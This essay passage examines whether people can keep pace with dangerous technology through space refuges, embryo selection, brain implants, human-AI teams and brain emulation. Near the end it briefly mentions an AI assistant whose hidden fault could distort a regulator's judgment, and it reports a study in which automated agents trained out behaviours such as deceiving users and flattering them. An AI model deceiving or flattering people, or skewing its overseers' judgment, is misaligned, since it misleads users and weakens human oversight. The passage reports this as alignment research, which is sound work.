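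Countries might find it easier to agree on narrower rules. Perkovich (2022), in a review of *Dark Skies*, warns that without enforceable rules, accidents or conflicts could set off cascades of debris and collisions, and space would then offer no escape from Earth's problems. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans nuclear weapons from orbit and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Countries could add requirements to share data on asteroid orbits and get international approval before moving an asteroid. They would do well to agree on these rules before anyone living beyond Earth can reach an asteroid.

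The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues for a much stricter condition in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026). He says people should not begin any effectively irreversible settlement until they have demonstrated robust ways to limit the suffering it could cause. His examples include independent colonies that can expand further. A self-sufficient refuge would probably be one of these, so his condition might delay it until after people needed it.

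### Who would go?

Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be almost everyone. A settlement of 5,000 people would have one place for every 1.6 million people alive today. Even the colony of a million in Musk's pay award would have room for only about one person in 8,000. More ships would hardly help, because the world's population grows by about 70 million a year, and ships would have to take away 190,000 people a day just to stop the growth.

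Money might decide who got places in a space settlement. Boston Review's review of *Dark Skies* names Musk, Jeff Bezos and Richard Branson as ultra-rich space enthusiasts, and Musk said in 2016 that he hoped to cut the price of a ticket to Mars to about $200,000. Most people could never pay that. Choosing settlers by skill is easier to defend, because a settlement without doctors or engineers would die. The organisers could then draw lots among everyone who qualified. Backers might answer that nobody would build the settlement without rich customers, which could justify selling some of the places, but hardly all of them. Ćirković lists complaints about elitism among the "frivolous and ideologically motivated nonsense" that critics write about space, but he doesn't answer them.

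Deudney also warns of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Presidents and the heads of technology companies have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them along with everyone else, and a place on Mars would weaken that reason. Life there would be so hard for decades that few of them would want to go, but believing that they can escape could still make them careless. On the other hand, Gottlieb cites Ord's suggestion that space settlement inspires people and so might increase the total amount they spend on protecting humanity.

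A refuge in space could make human extinction less likely while putting everyone on Earth in more danger. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth, and a refuge would survive it half the time. The refuge cuts the chance of extinction to 5%. If the refuge also makes powerful people careless enough to raise the chance of the catastrophe to 12%, the chance of extinction is 6%, still below the original 10%. But among eight billion people, the extra two percentage points mean 160 million more expected deaths.

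### What is the survival of the species worth?

Whether that trade is acceptable depends on why extinction is bad. One reason might be that it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Gottlieb cites an estimate of 10¹⁵ people still to come, which assumes a 1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years with ten billion people in every century. If we rank outcomes by total well-being, cutting the chance of extinction by four percentage points is worth 40 trillion expected lives, far more than the 160 million lost. Ranking outcomes by average well-being would also favour the refuge, provided that future people live better than people have so far.

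Strict person-affecting views give the opposite answer, because they hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Nobody is worse off for never having existed, so the missing future people don't count, and the refuge in the example is bad for nearly everyone alive. Gottlieb finds a moderate version more plausible, on which creating a good life has some value, though less than improving the life of someone who already exists. With 10¹⁵ lives in question, even a little value for each adds up to a large total.

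Some philosophers would avoid counting lives altogether. Johann Frick, whom Gottlieb cites, has argued that humanity is valuable for its own sake. That view gives people a reason to want a refuge even if they could never go there themselves, but it leaves open how many deaths a better chance of humanity's survival would justify.

The future also has to be good on balance. Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment from the researcher David Althaus, who asks how many people would have to live in a utopia to justify creating a world in which 100 others suffer extremely. Anyone who gives a very large number should care more about making the future good than about making sure there is one. If Torres is right that people in a settled galaxy would live in constant fear of war, even someone who judges outcomes only by total well-being might not want humanity to settle it.

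In his 2019 paper, Gottlieb sketches a possible argument for a duty to settle Mars. On this argument, people have a duty to ensure humanity's long-term survival, so they must take on the feasible projects that make survival most likely, and settling Mars is one of them. Gottlieb is responding to the philosopher Ian Stoner, who wanted to leave Mars undisturbed for science. He asks readers to imagine that scientists could get a cure for cancer only by destroying a newly discovered pyramid, with a 30% chance of success. He expects most people to approve, and he thinks they should accept similar odds on Mars.

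The comparison answers Stoner's objection, because in both cases the main loss is to science, but it doesn't answer the moral hazard objection, where the loss falls on people who never agreed to it. Gottlieb also admits that he hasn't compared Mars with alternatives such as reducing nuclear stockpiles, which he would need to do to fully defend the claim that Mars is among the best projects. In his 2023 chapter he quotes Schwartz and colleagues (2021), who say that settlement should not replace efforts to reduce threats on Earth. They suggest that any duty to extend human life may attach to all human beings. If it does, people who settle Mars still owe protection to the billions who stay behind.

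## How much smarter could biology make people, and how soon?

Enhancement can prevent a catastrophe only if it raises ability by enough, in enough people, before the danger arrives (B4). The biological methods available today raise IQ by a few points at best. Methods that might do much more have not yet worked in people, and most would help only children who haven't been conceived yet.

Researchers usually measure such gains in IQ points. Test makers scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, is 15. A gain of 7 points would move an average person past about 18% of the population. IQ predicts fairly well how people do at school and at work, but it doesn't measure patience or flexibility, the other two qualities on von Neumann's list. Single scores are also noisy. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic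 embryo selection*, a critical essay, reports that when people retake a test after 30 days, their two results differ by 8 points on average. Too few people score above 160 for test makers to calibrate results much higher, so an IQ of 200 is an extrapolation.

### Schooling and drugs

School has the best evidence behind it. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised IQ by about one to five points, depending on the study design. Norway, for example, began lengthening compulsory schooling from seven years to nine in 1955, and young men's IQ scores at about age 19 rose by 3.7 points for each extra year. It is less clear whether school improves reasoning in general or mainly the skills used in the tests. Most people who develop or regulate advanced technology already have at least sixteen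 years of education, so more schooling would increase the number of capable people without making the most capable much smarter.

Drugs offer smaller gains. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1. Those gains would equal about 3 and 2 points on an IQ scale, but the trials mostly tested memory and attention, and the effect wears off with the drug. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 adults a harder task, choosing which objects to pack in a limited space to get the most value. On stimulants, people worked longer and made more moves but chose them less well.

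Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, dismisses both drugs and brain training as "weaksauce". He advocates genetic enhancement and cites no trials, but the trials of drugs largely support him. He also argues that effects should be small because a simple change to the brain that raised intelligence without drawbacks would probably have evolved already. There are exceptions. For example, people now have plenty of food to support a brain that uses more energy.

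### How embryo selection works

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and usually transfers one embryo at a time. Before the transfer, the clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and have a laboratory read their DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up many thousands of DNA variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with higher test results in large studies of adults. The parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. Scoring doesn't change the embryos' DNA, so the parents might have had the same child without it.

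Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, analysed how much this could achieve. The expected gain over choosing an embryo at random is roughly

gain = *E*(*n*) × *S* × *r*.

Here *E*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. *S* is the spread, in IQ points, of the genetic differences among sibling embryos. The predictor's accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between the embryos' scores and their true genetic values, from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one.

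The usual value of *S* is 7.5 points. IQ has a variance of 15², or 225. If genes account for half of that, the genetic variance is about 112, and half of this, about 56, lies between children of the same parents. *S* is the square root of 56, or about 7.5.

With ten embryos and a perfect predictor, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 IQ points, which is Shulman and Bostrom's maximum for ten embryos. With an accuracy of 0.4, it is 4.6 points. Adding embryos helps surprisingly little, because each one is less likely than the last to beat the best so far. Even a thousand embryos and a perfect predictor would give only about 24 points. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

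In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested the idea with the predictors of the time. They took the DNA of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random as if they were couples, and simulated the embryos each pair would produce. Choosing the top embryo raised predicted IQ by about 2.5 points from five embryos and about 3 points from ten. Their score explained only 4.3% of the variance in test results, a correlation of 0.21. Genes account for half of the variance, so dividing the correlation by the square root of one half gives an *r* of about 0.29. For five embryos, the formula gives 1.16 × 7.5 × 0.29, or 2.5 points, which matches the simulation.

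A particular family may gain much less than the average from choosing an embryo by its genetic score. Karavani and colleagues also studied height in 28 large families whose children had grown up, treating the siblings as if they were embryos to choose from. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family's average in five. This happened even though the score explained 24% of the differences in height between people, far more than the IQ score explained for IQ.

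### What has improved since 2019

Several companies, including Herasight, now sell parents intelligence scores for their embryos (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, made the boldest recent claim when it announced a new score in September 2026. The company expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). But parents who chose without a score would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the gain is half the gap, about 7 points. With five embryos, the gain is about 5 points, twice the 2019 estimate.

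These figures correspond to an accuracy of about 0.62 in the formula. The table compares the gains in IQ points at that accuracy with those from the 2019 score and a perfect one.

| Embryos | 2019 score (*r* = 0.29) | Nucleus's claim (*r* = 0.62) | Perfect score (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 11.7 | 18.8 |

Part of the improvement comes from better data and statistics, and part comes from a correction for noise in the test results. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study whose reasoning test has 13 questions and takes two minutes. When people take that test twice, their results correlate at only about 0.6. Nucleus adjusted for this noise and concluded that its score explains about 19% of the differences in underlying ability between siblings. Without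 the adjustment, the figure would be about 11%, and the gain from choosing among ten embryos would be 5.5 points instead of 7. Adjusting is reasonable in principle, because the noise isn't part of a child's ability, but the result then depends on measuring the noise correctly.

Correcting for test noise also helps explain why published estimates of the maximum gain disagree. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a 2022 sibling study's estimate that all common DNA variants together explain 14% of the differences in IQ, and calculates that selecting from ten embryos could add at most 6 points. Nucleus claims more than that. But if the tests in the 2022 study were as noisy as the Biobank's, correcting for noise would raise the maximum to about 8 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an earlier analysis that used estimates from unrelated people,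 put it at 9. So if Nucleus is right, its score is already close to the limit for common variants, and further progress would have to come mostly from rare ones, which are much harder to study.

Nobody outside the company has confirmed that it is right. Herasight reports a similar result for siblings, but it keeps its scoring method secret, so outsiders can't fully check that either. A week before the Nucleus launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The two sides may be arguing about different claims, because a score can raise the average and still usually miss the smartest embryo, as the height study showed. But advertisements that suggest otherwise mislead parents. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that doctors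 should not yet use polygenic screening at all.

The most direct test would be to measure the IQs of children chosen through embryo testing, but most of them are babies or not yet born. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, notes that most of the data comes from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. Even if researchers begin following these families now, they won't have good IQ results until the mid-2030s.

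### What geneticists object to

Genetic scores often predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people. Studies of unrelated people pick up some variants only because they are more common in prosperous families or regions. Siblings share a home, so those variants don't explain why one does better than another. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains why companies have to check their scores on siblings. Nucleus and Herasight have both done so, which answers much of this objection.

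Ancestry is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to enhance many people. Most genetic studies have recruited people of European descent, and Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that scores work badly for people the data doesn't represent. The siblings in Nucleus's data were all of European ancestry too. Most of the world's parents would therefore get less than the advertised gain until researchers run similar studies in Asia and Africa.

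Genes also affect more than one trait. Karavani and colleagues report that variants linked to higher IQ tend to lower the risk of most psychiatric disorders but raise the risk of autism and anorexia. Strong selection for growth and milk has left chickens and dairy cattle with serious health problems. Raising IQ by a few points would probably bring only small side effects, but raising it by 50 could bring large ones. Parents could also select against the side effects, but they would then gain less IQ. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, they get only half the gain in each that they would get by selecting for it alone.

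### Repeated selection

Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to repeat embryo selection many times before any child is born. Technicians would choose the best embryo from a batch, turn its stem cells into eggs or sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from another chosen embryo, and select again from the new batch. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia article on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the proposal's current form to Shulman in 2009. Each generation would take months instead of decades, and traits could in theory shift by several standard deviations.

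Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 36 IQ points at the accuracy Nucleus claims, or 58 with a perfect predictor. The real gain would be lower because each round leaves less genetic variation to select from, and a score that works in today's population becomes less reliable for embryos unlike anyone in it.

The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. In 2016 Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory, and some of these eggs produced healthy pups. By 2024 researchers had made only immature precursors from human stem cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon instead placed the nuclei of skin cells in donated human eggs. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and they had abnormal chromosomes. *Iterated embryo selection* cites an older forecast from the website Metaculus that the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm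 would come in the mid-2030s. It also reports that only 13% to 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence, though approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

### Editing embryos

Editing could give a child variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He had tried to alter a single gene, and his changes didn't match the natural variant he was copying. Each common variant has a tiny effect on IQ, so a large gain would take hundreds of edits, and each edit would add to the risk of damage.

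Benson-Tilsen thinks the method that will work is germline engineering, his term for making a baby from a cell with a chosen genome. Technicians would produce that genome by editing, by repeated selection or by picking out whole chromosomes. He estimates that this could add about 50 IQ points if they raised the polygenic score by ten standard deviations. Existing scores explain at least a ninth of the variance in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least a third. He therefore calculates that IQ would rise by a third as much as the score, or about 3.3 standard deviations.

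That calculation assumes that effects measured among ordinary people keep adding up far beyond the observed range. It also uses a score's accuracy among unrelated people, and part of that accuracy reflects social circumstances. He acknowledges that the plan is missing a step. A normal egg or sperm carries chemical marks that control when its genes switch on, and nobody knows how to put the correct marks on an engineered cell.

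Benson-Tilsen's eventual goal is to create many people with IQs of about 205, seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would be that intelligent by chance, and roughly 117 billion people have ever lived. He thinks only such people could solve the philosophical problems involved in building safe AI. He acknowledges the uncertainty in all this and describes the numbers in his overview's summary table as made up.

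Companies have begun working on embryo editing. Preventive, which announced $30 million in funding in 2025, and Manhattan Genomics both say they want to prevent inherited disease, while Bootstrap Bio has also shown interest in enhancement. None had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells embryo selection, so he has a commercial reason to think so, but the current science supports him.

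The law treats editing embryos very differently from selecting them. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of this, through a clause it renews with the agency's budget. But Karavani and colleagues found no American rule against selecting embryos for intelligence. China and Israel prohibited selection for traits, and Britain and most of Europe allowed embryo testing only for serious medical conditions.

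Patients can already get around national limits. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British IVF patients were using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data, which they could send to Herasight in the United States for scoring. This is another case of the pacing problem, in which enhancement is the technology that outpaces the law.

### Editing the brains of living adults

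Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen gives an optimistic upper limit of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, but lists several reasons the real gain might be far smaller. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing and are no longer active in adults. Editing tools can also damage DNA, and they are hard to deliver to enough of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons.

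Doctors can already treat a few brain diseases with gene therapy. In 2024 US regulators approved a treatment for a rare inherited disorder, using surgery to infuse a working copy of one gene into a small region of the brain. No clinical trial has attempted enhancement, which would need hundreds of different changes across much of the brain, in healthy people who have a lot to lose if it goes wrong.

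Animal experiments give another reason for caution. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) describes how scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce is enthusiastic about genetic enhancement and expects people to experiment on themselves later this century, but he concedes that proper trials of radical changes would take decades.

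Benson-Tilsen also suggests transplanting neurons grown in a laboratory, or using signalling molecules to restore adults' childhood capacity for learning. He admits that he hasn't looked into the second idea enough to know whether it makes sense. Apart from drugs and training, the remaining option for people who are already adults is brain implants.

### When enhanced people would be ready

A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052. If repeated selection or embryo editing became safe enough to use in 2040, which is optimistic, the first children would turn 25 in 2065. These are the chances that the danger has not struck by each of those dates, under the same illustrative assumptions as for space settlements.

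| Method | First adults aged 25 | Danger at 1% a year | Danger at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 2052 | 77% | 26% |
| Repeated selection or embryo editing | 2065 | 68% | 14% |

This is better than the cautious estimate for a settlement on Mars, but the first enhanced adults would be few. Even if every method worked perfectly tomorrow, the children would still have to grow up. Pearce expects cumulative change through the germline to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Benson-Tilsen answers that there is probably enough time before AI surpasses people, and that delaying AI is useful only if somebody has a way out to work on in the meantime.

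The effect of embryo selection also depends on how many people use it. About 100,000 babies a year are born through IVF in the United States. If all their parents chose the best of five embryos and gained the 5 IQ points that Nucleus claims, average IQ among all American newborns would rise by less than 0.2 points. Selection would have a larger effect at the top, because a small rise in a group's average greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. About 380 of those 100,000 children would have an IQ over 145, compared with about 135 children without selection. But nearly 5,000 such children are already born in the United States each year, so the increase would be about 5%.

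Repeated selection could produce as many children with an IQ over 145 from far fewer families. If it added 36 points, a thousand children would include about 270 above that level, slightly more than selection would add among all 100,000 IVF babies. A single government or wealthy foundation could pay for a programme of that size, but the children would still be in primary school in 2050.

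## Can people keep pace by joining their minds to machines?

Brain implants and AI assistants work for people who are already adults, so they avoid the long wait for enhanced children to grow up. Merging with machines also has a promise that biology lacks, because a person who is partly a computer should improve as quickly as computers do and never fall far behind technology.

Kurzweil (2001) made the most ambitious version of this case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years and accepted that unenhanced people would eventually think too slowly to follow it. But he expected people to become "vastly smarter as we merge with our technology". The biological brain's capacity is fixed, while the machine part would keep growing until it did nearly all the thinking. Kurzweil still regarded the result as human because people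 would have modelled the machine part on their own brains.

Musk has a narrower version of this idea. He co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and said in a 2018 interview that its long-term purpose was to let people live in symbiosis with AI. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that he thought people had "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow to communicate what the mind contains.

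Both versions assume that joining a person to a fast machine produces something fast. A rule from computer design called Amdahl's law shows when it doesn't. Let *f* be the share of a job that the person has to do, and let *k* be how many times faster the machine does the rest. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

If a person has to do a tenth of a job, a machine that does the rest ten times as fast makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast. A machine a thousand times as fast makes it 9.9 times as fast, and no machine can make it more than ten times as fast. To go beyond that, the person has to hand over more of the job and more of the control. An implant could help by speeding up the person's share, which is what Musk hopes for.

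### How implants read the brain

When a paralysed person tries to move a finger, neurons in the brain's movement area still fire, and electrodes placed there can detect this activity. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which movements and turns them into letters. A language model then corrects the text. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people who typed this way after calibrating the device with as few as 30 sentences. The faster one reached 22 words (110 characters) a minute and got 1.6% of the words wrong.

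Other implants read attempted speech. News India Times' *She lost her voice* reports on a 68-year-old woman whose illness makes her speech very hard to understand. Her Connexus implant, made by Paradromics, has more than 400 electrodes in the brain area that controls speech. When she tries to make a "p" sound, the electrodes detect the attempt even if her mouth can't complete it. AI software assembles these attempted sounds into words and sentences, which a computer reads aloud.

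Engineers compare the speed of these devices in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English text is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so 110 characters a minute is about 1.8 bits a second.

Neuralink had 21 participants by the end of January 2026. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's own figures, reports that some participants typed up to 40 words a minute, about 3.3 bits a second, by matching letters to imagined fingers. With a cursor, several matched the 8 to 10 bits a second that able-bodied people manage with a mouse, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says several exceeded that range, but nobody outside the company has checked either account.

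*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, from testing Paradromics' Connexus on a benchmark used before trials in people. Paradromics' *Think Fast* describes the result as over 20 times faster than the first reported performance of systems like Neuralink's. But Neuralink's figures come from people choosing where to move a cursor. The benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, which doesn't show that a person could use all of that capacity.

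In his NASA paper *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that a connection carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick items from menus. He wrote that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Brown University's typing implant, 2026 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, 2026 | up to 3.3 |
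| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink cursor, fastest reported participant | over 10 |
| Connexus, preclinical benchmark | over 200 |
| Vinge's useful connection, 1993 | 100 |
| Vinge's optic-nerve connection, 1993 | 1,000,000 |

The cursor figures count choices among targets and the typing figures count English text, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the best human result is about a tenth of what Vinge considered useful in 1993. Progress has also been slow by the standards of AI. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares the new typing speed with the 90 characters a minute that researchers reported for an earlier implant in 2021, a gain of 22% in five years. Speech implants are faster, and one had reached 62 words a minute by 2023, but that is only about half the speed of a good typist.

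Vinge knew that the larger connection would be hard to build. Engineers would need to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes precisely. Adding a new channel to the brain would be far harder than taking over an existing one. He suggested that a brain might learn to use a new channel if the electrodes were present while the brain was forming, and proposed trying this in animal embryos. Even if this worked, people would again have to wait for children to grow up.

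### Is bandwidth the real limit?

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, think Musk has misidentified the problem. They gathered measurements of how much information people handle when typing, playing video games or memorising things, and most came out near 10 bits a second. An expert typist produces ten characters a second at one bit each. Because finger speed could explain that limit, they also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A record-holder inspected the scrambled cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. Identifying one arrangement out of all possible ones takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits a second while hardly needing to move. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards managed about 18 bits a second.

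The eyes send the brain up to 100 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister conclude that almost all of this information is lost before it reaches the part of the mind that makes decisions, which seems to follow only one train of thought at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes connected them, so they suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

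The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. The paper's table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and speech at 39, and the number of bits in a task depends on which differences the researchers decide to count. But even 50 bits a second would not change the argument much, since AI developers can make their systems many times faster by adding computers.

Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, has an interest in defending fast implants, but he concedes most of this. He writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a device with complete access to a person's thoughts could transmit everything the person wanted to do over a 1959 telephone modem, at 100 bits a second. He still wants high data rates, partly because a device has to record the brain in detail before it can pick out the few bits that matter, much as a speed camera needs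 a sharp photograph to read a short number plate. He also thinks people with disabilities want to see and move for themselves, not just receive a description of the scene. Helping them do so is a good reason to build implants, but it has nothing to do with keeping up with AI.

Every measurement so far comes from people acting through ordinary bodies, so the brain may form plans faster than the body can carry them out, and an implant might be able to read them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open empirical question but gives reasons for doubt. The brain evolved to control a body at the body's own speed. An implant that read deeper would also pick up words a person had considered and rejected, so the person would have to confirm which ones to send. As recording improves, confirmation takes up a larger share of the time, which is again the *f* in Amdahl's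 law.

Jiang also doubts that an implant could load skills into a brain. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her muscles and years of correcting her mistakes, so copying her brain activity into someone else would not let that person play. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

A few bits of information can achieve a lot if the recipient already understands the situation. An engineer who tells an experienced colleague to "do it like last time" may set off a week of work. A keyboard is enough to send such an instruction, so an implant isn't necessary. Whether people can keep pace depends on how much the machine can do with a short instruction and whether a person still improves the result.

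### Teams of people and machines

In 1993, Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed admitting teams of people and computers to chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wanted to know whether a person could use that power to play even better. He hoped admitting these teams would help intelligence amplification as much as admitting computers had helped AI.

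In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each using a computer, a format Kasparov called advanced chess. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. With them, the match ended 3–3, because the computers caught the tactical errors that Kasparov would normally have punished.

Freestyle tournaments then allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at knowing which program to trust in which kind of position. Kasparov concluded that an average player with a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a worse method.

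The human contribution then faded as the programs improved. At a 2014 freestyle event, mixed teams reportedly still won more games than programs playing alone, 53 to 42. By 2017 a program playing alone reportedly took first place in a similar tournament. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, almost every game at the top now ends in a draw. People seem to have stopped adding strength within about twenty years of Deep Blue's victory, though no single event settles the date. Chess suits machines unusually well because the rules never change and every game has a clear result, so people could keep adding something for longer in work such as drafting laws.

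Studies of other tasks found a similar pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI improved the results when people were better than it, but adding people usually made the results worse when the AI was better, apparently because they couldn't tell when to overrule it. The losses were largest when the task was to make a decision. Teams did better at creating things such as text, though few of the experiments tested this.

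Those experiments are older than the current AI models, but later ones suggest something similar. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do. Language models from 2024 named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from several suggestions. So the weak point was communication, which training or better software might partly fix.

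Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2025 from an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. One person with AI developed product ideas about as well as two people without it. This shows that AI helped the people, but the researchers didn't test AI alone, so we can't tell whether the people improved on what it would have produced by itself. That matters more for the merging argument, because if the machine does better alone, competitors will tend to leave the person out, just as Vinge expected them to favour less restricted machines.

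### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole-brain emulation would replace a person's slow biological brain with a computer that imitates it closely enough to think as that person does. Sandberg and Bostrom described three steps in a 2008 roadmap. Technicians first scan a preserved brain in enough detail to see its connections, which currently means cutting it into extremely thin slices. Software then traces each neuron in the images and works out how strongly it affects the others. Finally, a computer simulates the whole network, along with some kind of body and surroundings.

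Scanning has advanced furthest. In 2024 researchers published a map of the roughly 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections in an adult fruit fly's brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, and the images filled 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is about 1.2 million times that volume, so images of the same quality would fill roughly two billion one-terabyte disks.

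Interpretation is much harder. AI traced most of the fly's neurons, but people still spent an estimated 33 years of combined work correcting its tracing. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, so at the same rate the corrections would take some 20 million years of work. A map of connections also leaves out much of what determines how strongly neurons influence each other. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a simulation that behaves fully like the worm.

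Researchers have also made some progress with simulation. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly map to build a simplified model that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a version of the model to a simulated fly body, though separate software turned its signals into leg movements. Late in 2025, researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. That model used general data about mouse brains, so it did not copy any individual mouse.

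A working human emulation could run faster than a brain and make copies of itself, so a few good regulators could become thousands. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster "weakly superhuman" and doubted that speed alone would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Faster minds might solve pacing problems caused by a shortage of expert time, but might not solve those that need a new kind of idea. Nobody can yet give a credible date for the first human emulation. It would need far better automated interpretation, so AI would probably have to improve a great deal first.

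### When the mental aid is the danger

Language models already correct the text from brain implants, and AI traces the neurons in brain maps. Of the ways to raise mental ability, using AI directly is the fastest to arrive and the easiest to spread, since it requires no surgery and millions of people already have it. CHIP.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) reports that a Neuralink participant has begun using his implant to give commands to an AI agent, Grok, which carries out tasks on a computer. Only one person has tried this prototype so far, and Neuralink has published no data on its speed or accuracy. The added ability comes from Grok rather than the implant, since anyone can type the same commands.

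AI can help people prepare for an engineered virus, but the argument for enhancement becomes circular when the danger is AI itself, because the systems that would help people most are also the ones that most need governing. A regulator might use an AI assistant made by the company she regulates, and a hidden fault in the assistant could distort her judgment about that fault.

An older model that people trust could help control a newer one, which would weaken the circularity. Machines might also devise the responses themselves, so nobody would need enhancement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested both ideas in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August. They chose ten ways in which AI models misbehave, including deceiving users and telling them what they want to hear. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in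 parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model. After about 30 minutes of training, the agent saw the model's scores on several public tests and tried again.

The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret from them. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the secret test for all ten faults. The methods the researchers chose for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

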